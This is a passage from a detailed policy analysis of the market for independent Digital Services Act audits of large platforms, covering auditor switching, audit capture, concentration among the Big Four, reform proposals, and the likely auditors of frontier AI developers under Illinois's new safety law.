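Even if X wanted a softer auditor, BDO may not have softened its audit to please X. A platform can get a gentler audit from an honest auditor by choosing a firm that already reads the rules in the platform's favour. Before the first reports came out, Terzis and colleagues warned that if auditors use different benchmarks, platforms may choose the auditor with the easiest ones.

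### Whether strict auditors lose their clients

Most platforms kept the auditors that criticised them. According to KPMG, 84% of services (16 of 19) received a negative overall opinion in 2024, and 83% (19 of 23) did in 2025. Scott counts negative opinions for every service except Wikipedia in 2024, perhaps because he treated missing overall opinions differently. Only X and AliExpress changed auditor after the 2024 audits, so at least 14 of the 16 services in KPMG's count stayed with the firm that had given them a negative opinion.

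This is weaker evidence than it seems, because failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Nearly every platform gets a negative opinion, so getting one can't be very embarrassing, and a platform that changed auditors would probably get another.

A negative conclusion on systemic risk is rarer and probably matters more to a platform. X was the only service to receive one in the first round, and it changed auditor. If the two changes of auditor had happened to services at random, X would have been one of those services about 11% of the time. This suggests that the negative conclusion and the change may be connected, but the evidence comes from only one company.

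Auditors kept criticising platforms after X switched auditors. KPMG's figures imply that two of 23 services received a negative conclusion on reducing systemic risks in 2025, compared with one of 19 the year before. The share of services that failed to properly notify people of decisions on content they had reported rose from 15% to 43%. But across all obligations, negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, which could mean better compliance, softer auditing or both.

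Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after FTI reached a negative conclusion on the site's protection of minors in 2025, and FTI reached the same conclusion in the next audit. This is the best counterexample to the idea that a strict auditor loses its client. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub had argued that site-wide age checks would push visitors to less safe alternatives and threaten their privacy. FTI's first negative conclusion was the bolder one, because the Commission had opened its case in May 2025 but had not yet announced a preliminary finding. Pornhub may have kept FTI because it respected the firm's work, or because few other firms want a pornography site as a client.

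AliExpress moved in the opposite direction from X. In 2024, KPMG withheld conclusions on AliExpress's systemic-risk duties. By 2026 its auditor was FTI, which concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products worked well enough. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a penalty for failures in the same area. FTI's earlier report on X would have made it an odd choice for a company seeking a lenient auditor.

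AliExpress's change of auditor has no known public explanation. The company may have wanted a lower fee, or KPMG may have developed a conflict of interest. Alternatively, KPMG may have decided to leave, which would be important evidence that large firms avoid some platforms, but nothing published shows that it did.

Since its report on X, FTI has lost one known client and gained two. Its strictness evidently did not stop it from winning clients, although all three were under investigation by the Commission and may have had fewer firms to choose from. It would also be useful to know whether Wikipedia hired Holistic AI again in 2026, after the firm's much harsher second audit.

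### How audit capture would work

Before the DSA became law, *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) warned that very large platforms could use their market power against their auditors. The paper called this threat audit capture and said it could lead auditors to overlook or play down risks to the public.

Laux and Sutcliffe (2022) explain in *Powerful Platforms Should Be Regulated* that audit firms have a reason to "play ball" with platforms, because only a few platforms need these audits and each chooses its own auditor. The auditor also depends on the platform for data, and its data scientists may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry they are auditing. Firms that please their clients get hired repeatedly until a few dominate the market.

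Laux compares this to the credit-rating business before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Three agencies held more than 90% of the market and earned more revenue by inflating their ratings of subprime mortgages. They also took their rivals' ratings into account, so their ratings were not independent.

The theory doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. An auditor that cares only about money will prefer leniency when:

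added chance of losing the client × value of the client > chance of contradiction × cost of embarrassment

In an example with invented figures, an auditor earns €0.6 million a year from a platform and could keep the client for nine more years, which makes the client worth €5.4 million. A harsh conclusion adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing the client, so it costs the auditor €1.08 million on average. A lenient conclusion carries a 5% chance that the Commission will publicly contradict it, which would cost the auditor €10 million in other business, or €0.5 million on average. With these figures, the auditor does better by being lenient unless the chance of contradiction is above about 11%.

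An open investigation makes a lenient conclusion riskier because it is more likely to be contradicted, but the auditor may still lose its client over a harsh one. Withholding the conclusion avoids both risks. The theory may therefore predict missing conclusions better than undeserved positive ones. This matches what large audit firms did in the first round, although they would have done the same if they had really lacked evidence.

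The fear of replacement can also keep new firms out, because a newcomer needs repeat business to recover its investment. In the earlier invented example, a large accounting firm needed three audits to break even and an algorithm specialist needed six. If a platform replaces its auditor with probability *p* each year, a firm can expect this many audits from it before reaching the DSA's ten-year limit:

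expected audits = (1 − (1 − *p*)^10) ÷ *p*

| Chance of replacement each year | Expected audits from one client | Large firm breaks even (needs 3)? | Specialist breaks even (needs 6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 15% | 5.4 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 3.2 | Yes | No |

The middle row is close to what happened after the first round, when two of 13 companies changed auditor. At that rate, a specialist with one client would lose money on average, while a large firm would still make a profit even if the rate doubled. A specialist that expected to be stricter than its rivals would have even more reason to stay out. But each replacement gives another firm a chance to enter, which is how BDO got its first known DSA client.

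The evidence for capture so far is mostly that the large firms reach similar judgements. Holznagel thinks the Big Four share an industry-friendly view of audits during investigations, and he praises FTI for documenting X's shortcomings anyway. This looks like the herding that Laux described among rating agencies. But firms that follow the same professional standards and trade-group advice would also reach similar conclusions, even if none feared losing a client.

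Critics of the DSA's rules expected capture for much the same reasons as Laux. In AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, the organisation and its partner AI Forensics warned that auditors might cater to platforms to keep lucrative contracts, as they say happens in financial auditing. They trusted outside researchers more, because those researchers have no contract with the platform to lose. But outside researchers don't get an auditor's access to internal systems and staff, so they can't simply replace auditors.

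Laux and colleagues wrote about a draft of the DSA, and the final law is stricter. It includes a 12-month ban on related consulting, which they had welcomed when the European Parliament suggested it. The ban makes it harder for a platform to reward a friendly auditor with other work on the same subjects. However, the platform still chooses its auditor, as Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* points out. Some reformers would take that choice away, but for now a platform that dislikes its audit can look for another firm the following year without telling the public why.

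## Effects of concentration and proposals to widen the market

A platform that wants a different auditor has few firms to choose from, since EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. Critics expect this concentration to let a few firms decide what the law means, make collusion easier, leave platforms short of auditors and spread the damage from accounting scandals to platform audits. So far there is good evidence only that the large firms have settled on a common approach to the law, and the other effects are mostly predictions.

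### Who decides what compliance means

Many DSA duties use words such as "timely" or "frequently" without giving a number, and Broughton Micova and Calef expected auditors to supply the numbers. They argued that whoever applies a new policy first has an advantage in defining its concepts and benchmarks. Verfassungsblog similarly warned that open-ended rules push auditors to act as regulators.

In the first round, the large firms mostly declined that role. Holznagel found that when EY audited Facebook, it used the text of each provision as its audit criterion and added Meta's own definition where there was one. He found no case in which EY interpreted the law itself or called Meta's definition inadequate. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta's threshold started at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour geographical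 block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous to offenders, but EY did not object.

The platforms have set the standards more than the auditors have, and because so few firms do the audits, most large platforms get the same deference. Albert notes that EY at Google Search, KPMG at AliExpress and Deloitte at Booking.com all recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none said whether a particular feature should have had one. All three also refused to give any assurance on how platforms design, operate and monitor their algorithms.

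Auditors also still withhold conclusions during investigations. In 2026, KPMG did not assess several of TikTok's duties because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating them, and Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of Shein, according to Scott and Jahangir.

More competition would not necessarily have produced more varied audits. BDO is outside the Big Four but follows the same industry advice. FTI, which is not an accounting firm, did more to explain its own standards, for instance by applying readability tests to X's terms of service. Even a market with ten accounting networks might produce audits much like the current ones, whereas a few more firms from other professions could make them noticeably more varied.

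### Whether the firms could collude

The large accounting firms compete for both financial and DSA audits, and Broughton Micova and Calef think this gives them more to gain from colluding. If EY undercut KPMG to win TikTok's DSA audit, for example, KPMG could retaliate by trying to win one of EY's much more valuable financial audits. Each firm might then leave the other's clients alone without agreeing to do so. But a firm that expects retaliation in both markets can also undercut its rivals in both at once, which weakens the threat.

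They also worry about "timed" monopolies, apparently meaning that firms would take turns holding a client because they cannot sell it several services at once. This has not happened so far, since most platforms have kept their auditor. That could be because the firms have divided up the market, or simply because changing auditors is a nuisance.

Nobody has published evidence of collusion over DSA audits, and competition authorities have barely looked for it even in financial auditing. The European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024) found that 21 of 24 national authorities had neither studied that market nor taken enforcement action in it between 2019 and 2021. Researchers could start by comparing DSA audit fees where the published contracts show them, as Google's does.

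### How much choice companies have

Companies often have little choice of financial auditor. *Audit expansion and the ‘butterfly effect’* (Demarigny, 2024) reports that 16% of tenders for financial audits in the EU drew one bid and 59% drew two or three. Demarigny worked for Mazars, which would benefit from limits on the Big Four, but his figures come from the European Commission's report.

The same report suggests that companies cause some of the shortage themselves. Of the audit committees surveyed (the board committees that select the auditor), 87% had sent tender documents only to firms they had picked, and a quarter of those had picked only the Big Four. About three-quarters ignored regulators' advice to announce the tender publicly so that other firms could bid. If platforms behave the same way, some firms may be missing from the DSA market because no platform invited them to bid.

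The Big Four earned 86% of the revenue from auditing listed companies, banks and insurers in 2021 but did only 59% of the audits, because they tend to have the largest clients. Both shares were higher in 2018, at 92% and 70%, partly because the figures from before Brexit included the UK.

These are still the latest official figures. The EU's financial services commissioner also used 2021 data in a 2025 speech (Albuquerque, *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque*). Forvis Mazars' *Audit fees benchmark and market structure of listed public interest entities* (2024) puts the Big Four's share of listed companies' audit fees in 2022 at over 87%, excluding Germany.

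The DSA and financial audit markets look about equally concentrated by revenue share, which is the fairer comparison because almost all designated services belong to very large companies. By number of audits, the DSA market is much more concentrated, with three firms doing 89% of the first round. Before the first DSA reports came out, Demarigny expected companies to give the new work to their financial auditors, and seven of the eight large American companies did.

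He also warned of "audit orphans", companies that need a new auditor and cannot find one. No designated service is known to have become one, and both X and AliExpress found replacement auditors. The risk is probably greatest for a platform that is unpopular with auditors and has already bought advice from several of them.

### Whether a scandal could spread

The "butterfly effect" in Demarigny's title is the idea that a failed financial audit could damage unrelated platform audits by the same firm. Suppose a large accounting firm misses a fraud at a bank, regulators suspend it, and its clients and staff leave. Its conclusion that a social network protects children would then lose credibility, or the network would have to find another auditor mid-year. Good supervision of platform audits would not prevent this, because the original mistake was in a financial audit. Mazars had raised the same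 concern in 2023.

EY's experience after the Wirecard scandal is a partial test of whether a scandal drives clients away from an auditor. Wirecard, a German payments company that EY audited, collapsed in 2020. In 2023 Germany fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on audits of public-interest companies for two years, according to Board Agenda's *Reform audit payment model, academic argues* (2024). During those two years, Google, Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Snap all used EY for their first DSA audits, so the scandal evidently did not deter them. One reason may be that accounting networks consist of legally separate national firms, and Google's contract was with the American firm.

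Albert cites BDO's fine in Britain as a sign of weakness in the industry the DSA relies on, but BDO is not known to have lost a DSA client over it.

Neither penalty threatened the firm's survival. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. A similar collapse today is unlikely, but concentration would make it far more disruptive. If EY closed, ten of the original 19 services would need a new DSA auditor at once, and the five companies that run them would also need a new financial auditor. Any firm that had recently advised one of these companies on DSA matters could not simply take over its DSA audit.

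### The case for large firms

Large firms have advantages in this work. An auditor with offices across the EU can check how a platform moderates posts in Polish or Greek without hiring outside help. It can also better afford to lose a client. The Big Four had an average EU turnover of about €6 billion in 2021, according to European Commission figures. A DSA audit worth €2.5 million would be about 0.04% of that, but half the income of a specialist with a turnover of €5 million.

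The comparison makes the large firm look slightly more independent than it is. The partner who leads the audit may depend on the client much more than the firm does, and the firm may want to keep other work it does for the client, such as EY's audit of Meta's accounts.

Large firms also have established quality control, and public inspectors check their financial audits. Even so, inspectors who reviewed 737 audits of public-interest companies found an average of 2.6 deficiencies per audit, though this figure covers smaller accounting firms as well as the Big Four. But a specialist outside the accounting profession may have no public inspector.

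The evidence that large firms produce more comparable reports is mixed. KPMG had to adapt Holistic AI's conclusions on Wikipedia for its benchmark study. But EY's and KPMG's methods also differed, so reports that look alike can still describe quite different work.

### Splitting the work

Platforms may already hire several auditors, but most see no reason to. Broughton Micova and Calef wanted to bar a firm that audits how a platform assesses its risks from auditing how the platform reduces them in the same year or the next two. This would make it cheaper for specialists to enter the market, and a second auditor could notice if the first had accepted a weak assessment. However, both firms would have to learn how the same algorithms work, and a platform that could find only one firm without conflicts of interest would be unable to comply.

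In a joint audit, two firms examine the same company and sign one opinion. A small firm such as Holistic AI could get experience with a large commercial platform by working alongside Deloitte, and the platform would find it easier to justify hiring an unfamiliar firm. But Holistic AI might share responsibility for the whole opinion, including parts it did not have the staff to check.

Evidence from financial auditing suggests that joint audits may widen the market, but it is inconclusive. Joint audits made up 16% of EU audits of public-interest companies in 2021, and 87% of them took place in France. France is one of 13 countries where the Big Four are not the four largest firms by number of public-interest company audits. But five of those countries reported no joint audits, so something else must explain the Big Four's smaller role in those five.

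Demarigny also lists caps on market share among the options for financial auditing. A cap of 30% of the services in the first DSA round would have limited EY to five audits instead of ten. EY could have complied by giving up Google's five services, but PwC could then have taken all of them, without any small firm getting work. An authority might also have to decide which clients lose their auditor.

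A cap on liability would be more useful to small firms. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, proposes fairer caps for smaller firms in financial auditing. In the DSA market, a legal cap would give every auditor some of the protection that EY negotiated with Google. But anyone harmed by a careless audit could recover less in damages.

### Changing auditors more often

An auditor may stay with the same platform for ten years. Broughton Micova and Calef wanted platforms to change their DSA auditors more often than they change their financial auditors. In *Proposed EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a policy paper for the Counter Extremism Project, Schindler (2021) also supported rotation, but only after several audits, because auditors need time to build expertise.

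The disagreement is mainly about fixed costs. In the earlier hypothetical example, an algorithm specialist had to do six audits to recover its investment. The table shows how shorter limits would affect the specialist, assuming that platforms also chose to replace 15% of their auditors each year and that each of the 28 services chose its auditor separately.

| Longest time with one auditor | Average audits per client | Clients the specialist needs | Services that change auditor each year |
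|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 years | 3.7 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 years | 2.6 | 3 | 11 |

A three-year limit would double the number of services looking for an auditor each year, but the specialist would need three clients instead of two. The specialist would still benefit overall if it could compete for those services on equal terms. If platforms just moved from EY to Deloitte to KPMG, faster rotation would make the specialist's position worse.

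Faster rotation would also make auditors less afraid of offending a client. In the earlier example of audit capture, an auditor with nine more years of work to lose did better by being lenient. With two more years to lose, a harsh audit would cost it €0.24 million on average, less than the €0.5 million cost of a lenient one, so it would do better by being honest. Regulators may therefore have to choose between making auditors more independent and increasing their number.

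Rotation has a mixed record in financial auditing. The EU made it compulsory for public-interest companies in 2014. In a European Commission survey, 12% of the audit committees that had changed auditor called the effect positive and 22% called it neutral, while about half said it was too early to tell or that they had not assessed it. Albuquerque says feedback suggests the 2014 rules improved competition, but the Jacques Delors Centre thinks they did not.

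### Who should pay and choose the auditor

Schindler suggested that platforms pay into a common fund according to their size, and that the fund pay the auditors. Like Laux, he had the record of the credit-rating agencies in mind. At €2.5 million per audit, 28 audits would cost €70 million a year.

A fund would solve the problem only if it also chose the auditors, without involving the platforms that finance it. If X still chose its auditor, it could replace FTI with BDO even if the fund paid for the audit.

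A public body, rather than the platform, could choose the auditor. In 2019, British MPs called independent appointment a "viable option" for financial auditing if other reforms failed. Under the DSA, independent appointment would remove the platform's power to punish a strict auditor and let a newcomer win work without persuading a platform's compliance department. But it would not create new expertise, and a cautious official might choose EY for the same reasons Google did.

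Wagner (2022), in *The next step towards auditing intermediaries*, went further and argued that a public body should do the auditing itself. None of the existing EU institutions seemed ideal for this:

- The European Court of Auditors knows how to audit but mainly examines public spending.
- The Fundamental Rights Agency understands the law but cannot analyse very large datasets.
- The Joint Research Centre has the technical skills but belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the DSA.

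An auditor chosen by the Commission could face the kind of pressure from a regulator that EY's partner described in connection with X, so Wagner also considered a new agency without powers to punish platforms.

### Common criteria and outside scrutiny

The common audit criteria that Mazars wanted would help newcomers. An official threshold for "frequently" posting illegal content, for example, would let a new firm test Facebook without having to judge Meta's definition. The firm would face less risk of liability if the Commission later disagreed with it, and entering the market would cost less because it could use the same test at every platform.

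Holznagel, by contrast, wants auditors to interpret the law themselves, and thinks disagreement between them is useful because it helps everyone work out what the law requires. That would produce more independent thinking but make audits riskier for small audit firms. Common criteria seem better for duties with deadlines and other simple thresholds, where disagreement does little to clarify the law. Auditors could still judge for themselves whether a platform's measures against election manipulation are effective.

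Whoever writes the audit criteria could also favour the platforms. Schindler warned against leaving the criteria entirely to voluntary industry standards. Broughton Micova and Calef wanted audit contracts to state how the parties interpret each obligation, so that regulators could correct those interpretations in later years. They also recommended that auditors consult outside experts and explain the evidence behind their thresholds.

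Civil society groups want a larger role in auditing platforms. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023) called for oversight of how platforms select auditors and for recognition of independent audits by researchers and non-profit groups. AlgorithmWatch argues that the Big Four often lack expertise in human rights. A platform can't replace outside groups as it can an auditor, but it can obstruct their work. In 2021, Facebook used its terms of service to force AlgorithmWatch to end a research project. Recognition would do little to fund the groups' work and would not make them eligible to sign an Article 37 audit.

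The cheapest proposal is for the Commission to monitor the market, which Mazars requested in 2023. The Commission could ask platforms how many firms they invited to bid and how many did, as it already asks audit committees about financial audits. This would not help any firm directly, but the answers would show whether the Commission should encourage more firms to bid or get platforms to invite more of them.

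### What the Commission has done by December 2026

The Commission has not adopted any of the larger reforms. Its 2024 report on financial auditing listed DSA audits among the new kinds of work regulators should watch, mainly because competition for such work might affect auditors' independence.

In September 2025, Albuquerque said there was no compelling case for far-reaching changes to the EU's financial audit rules. She promised only to consult on supervision, and complained that the Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB), the group of national audit regulators, had no legal authority or budget of its own. In March 2026, the CEAOB discussed its response to the consultation (CEAOB, 2026). The Commission plans to present a proposal in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Portuguese news outlet ECO (*Iniciativa de Bruxelas para reformar supervisão das auditoras europeias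 será conhecida*, 2026).

The chair of the CEAOB wants the organisation to become the single supervisor of audit firms in Europe. This could make the Big Four's financial audits more reliable and reduce the risk of the scandals that Demarigny fears. It is less clear whether it would improve DSA audits, because the plans concern the accounting profession, and FTI and Holistic AI are not accounting firms.

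The DSA is also under review. On 4 December 2026, the Commission asked for evidence by 22 January 2027 on how well the law works. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several provisions the review will cover, including complaint handling and codes of conduct, but not independent audits. The list is not exhaustive, so critics of the audit market can still raise the subject. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national DSA authorities, did not mention audits either when it described its priorities for 2027.

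The Commission aims to finish the full review by November 2027, around when platforms are due to publish their fourth round of audits. It could make some changes sooner, for example by telling auditors when they may withhold a conclusion during an investigation.

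## The supply of auditors for frontier AI developers

OpenAI has to find an auditor for ChatGPT under the DSA in 2027, and a new law in Illinois will probably require it to hire one again in 2028. The Illinois law's audit requirement applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These audits cover the developers' precautions against disasters such as AI-assisted biological attacks, whereas DSA audits cover matters like content moderation and advertising. Under both laws, the company chooses and pays a private auditor, and no public body approves the auditor first.

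### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It requires yearly audits of developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first meets these criteria if that is later.

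The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act. Section 10 mainly requires the developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act lists the subjects the plan must cover, such as the security of unreleased models, but the developer decides how strict to be. An auditor might have to conclude that a company with weak safeguards complied, because the company had never promised stronger ones.

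The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show competence. It needs experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by using a subcontractor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Unlike the DSA, the Act does not specifically ban a firm from auditing a company it has recently advised on the same matters, and it does not limit how many years a firm may keep a client.

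Auditors get no protection from liability. The Act does not let injured people sue over a breach of the Act itself, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

The auditors' work will also be public. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the staff involved and any conflicts of interest they had. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, but it may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

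### Laws in other places

Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York first passed an independent audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The Illinois legislature kept its audit requirement, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

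California has instead regulated the auditors, through two laws signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, one will require auditors to join a state register before they sell or conduct AI audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The other creates a voluntary official status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It states that no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

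That could change. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations on site at frontier AI companies.

Virginia is studying whether to license AI auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Two members of Congress have released a draft "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that large developers hire for audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Illinois could accept compliance with such an act instead of its own law if the federal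 audits were at least as strict.

For the EU, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites only a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. That draft recommended that companies assess whether they will follow their own frameworks, which is a self-assessment rather than an outside audit. The DSA requires an audit of ChatGPT, but that audit covers OpenAI's duties as the provider of a very large search engine. Some demand for outside reviews is voluntary. Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had committed to outside compliance reviews by May 2025, when the paper came out.

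### How many audits to expect

The Illinois law could cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the five companies named in Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*. A few more may qualify, because the law also applies to developers elsewhere whose models people in Illinois can use. Five to ten audits a year is a reasonable guess for 2028, compared with 28 under the DSA. The guess will soon be easier to check, because large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have filed.

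The number of models will grow much faster than the number of audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, but a developer needs only one audit a year, however many such models it has. The DSA, by contrast, required Google to get five audits.

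With so few clients, the market will look concentrated whoever wins the work. If five developers each hired a different auditor, the HHI would be 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated under the American merger guidelines.

A small market also makes it harder to recover the cost of entering. In the earlier invented example, each audit earned €0.5 million and a firm wanted to recover its investment within three years. The table shows what share of each market the firm would have to win to do so.

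| Type of firm (invented numbers) | Clients needed | Share of 28 DSA services | Share of 10 developers | Share of 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm that needs technical staff | 1 | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Specialist that needs assurance staff | 2 | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Firm that needs both | 4 | 14% | 40% | 80% |

Higher fees would help, since the specialist could break even after two years with a single client if each audit earned €1.5 million. Frontier AI developers can afford that, but the law gives them only a modest financial reason to pay it. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to get an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. EY's contract with Google allowed an average of $2.4 million per DSA audit. A developer that cared only about money might therefore prefer the first fine to the audit, although few developers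 would want the bad publicity.

### Who could do the work

The candidates have different gaps, as the table shows in general terms.

| Candidate | Experience of signing audit opinions | Knowledge of frontier AI | Main income | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Extensive | Limited, but they can hire | Client fees | Selling or using the developer's products |
| Model evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Little | Extensive | Donations, grants or contracts | Earlier research with the developer |
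| New AI assurance companies | Little so far | Varies | Client fees or investors | Dependence on their first clients |
| Product-testing and security companies | Some, mostly in certification | Strong on security, weaker on model behaviour | Client fees | Earlier security work for the developer |
| Government institutes | Little | Can be strong | Public money | Pressure from their own government |

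*Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (Korea Times, 2026) makes much the same comparison. It argues that accounting firms can hire technical people but will find it hard to fit those people's expertise into an audit that meets professional standards. Evaluators know the technology but test models rather than certify compliance, and standards bodies write methods but don't audit anyone. Its two authors run AIQA Global, an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if legislators decided that AI needs a new auditing profession.

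The accounting firms' gap in technical expertise may matter less for the audit that Illinois requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* separates compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework is good enough. Illinois requires a compliance review. If a framework requires a named executive to approve every release after reading the results of safety tests, an accountant can check the approvals, the dates and the documents the executive received. But it takes a specialist to judge whether the tests could have detected a dangerous ability.

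The large accounting firms also have a head start. EY did the first DSA audits of Google and Meta and audits both companies' accounts. BDO audited X, which merged with xAI in 2025, and OpenAI must choose a DSA auditor before the first Illinois audits begin. Of the five likely clients, only Anthropic has had no reason to deal with a DSA auditor. If developers also tend to hire the firm that audits their accounts, as most large American platforms did, EY will probably audit Google and Meta.

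Smaller accounting firms are starting to certify AI agents, which is related to auditing frontier developers. In November 2026 Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced that it could certify agents against AIUC-1, a private standard for their security and reliability. Its trial audit was of Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. In these audits, Sensiba reviews code, settings and logs, while the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the standard, attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. An accounting firm and METR could divide a frontier audit similarly. But the Underwriting Company also accredits the assessors, so it decides who may do the work and does the most technical part itself. Certifying a customer-service agent is also much easier than checking how Anthropic manages the risk of biological weapons.

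*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the main proposal for a new kind of auditor. It calls for both for-profit and non-profit auditors, and suggests that they subcontract or form consortia where one organisation lacks the necessary skills. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a research organisation that promotes such audits, and the paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know the problem well, but some of their employers could be hired to do the audits.

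Security companies could take a clearly defined part of the audit, because every framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased models from theft. A government institute is a less natural fit. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it would be odd for a private company to hire a foreign public body to certify that it complied with Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or keep up with the industry.

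### How the barriers compare

The barriers to auditing platforms would probably all affect frontier audits, but not equally. These judgements are inferences from the two sets of rules and the first DSA audits.

| Barrier | Compared with platform audits | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Weaker on paper, stronger in practice | Clear rules on which ties matter |
| Liability | Stronger | Caps on damages, combined with insurance |
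| Scarce expertise | Stronger, though the work needs few people | Subcontracting |
| Dependence on a few clients | Stronger for specialists | Other AI audits to sell |

### Conflicts of interest

The Illinois rule is hard to apply because it bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer without defining "financial interest" or exempting small holdings. Read literally, it could disqualify a firm whose pension fund owned a few Alphabet shares. But it might not stop a firm from helping Meta write its framework in 2027 and then auditing Meta's compliance with it in 2028, which would be a clear conflict under the DSA.

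The text of the Act mentions only financial interests, so the Korea Times article goes too far in claiming that it forbids developers from hiring evaluators with whom they have a research relationship. An unpaid joint study of deceptive behaviour in a model is not obviously a financial interest. Ordinary fees alone cannot disqualify a firm either, because the Act allows the developer to pay its auditor.

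An evaluator could still end up checking its own work. A developer's framework must describe how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer must disclose how far those parties were involved in testing each new model. If METR tested a model for OpenAI and then audited OpenAI, it would have to judge whether OpenAI had used METR properly. California's new rules forbid registered auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, according to Mondaq. Illinois has no explicit rule against this, but a careful evaluator would probably choose one role or the other. A developer that hires an evaluator for testing may therefore lose a candidate for its audit, just as a platform does under the DSA when it hires a firm as a consultant.

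Accounting firms have a different problem, because they are customers of the companies they might audit and sometimes help sell those companies' products. Deloitte has reportedly formed an alliance with Anthropic, and PwC with OpenAI. How much this matters depends on the terms. A firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff is an ordinary customer and could switch to a rival product. A firm that earns money from selling the developer's model to its own clients has a reason to want the developer to look safe. If such alliances ruled out Deloitte at Anthropic and PwC at OpenAI, each developer could still ask the other three Big Four firms.

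Conflicts of interest probably matter most for technical specialists. Any of several accounting networks could check documents and approvals, but few independent organisations can judge tests of a frontier model, and developers have good reasons to work with those few long before an audit.

### Liability for a catastrophe

The worst outcome of a DSA audit is usually a large fine for the platform and embarrassment for the auditor. The Illinois audits concern events that the law measures in dozens of casualties or billions of dollars. EY capped what Google could recover from it at a year's fees, and an AI auditor could ask for the same terms, but such a cap binds only the client. American courts are generally more willing to hear outsiders' claims over physical injury than over lost money, and people have sued safety inspectors over such injuries.

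Under the earlier rule, a firm should accept an audit if the profit exceeds the probability of a claim times the loss. Suppose an audit earns a profit of $600,000, and a missed danger could leave the auditor owing $1 billion. A large firm should accept only if it thinks the chance of such a claim is below 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability for a new technology.

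A small firm with $5 million in assets and no insurance can't lose more than $5 million, so by the same calculation it could accept any chance of that loss below 12%, though its founders may still not want to risk the company. Liability for a catastrophe could therefore deter wealthy firms most, leaving the audits to those least able to compensate the victims. In the DSA market, liability probably deters small firms most, because the losses are small enough for a global network to absorb.

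The audit's narrow scope gives the auditor some protection. An auditor that reported only that a developer followed its own framework could argue that it never vouched for the framework's quality. It also would not have to decide, as DSA auditors do, whether measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The strength of this defence depends on how clearly the developer writes its framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that several developers' frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" ask for outside advice. An auditor would have to either pass such a commitment automatically or decide for itself what the company should have done.

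### Scarce experts and few clients

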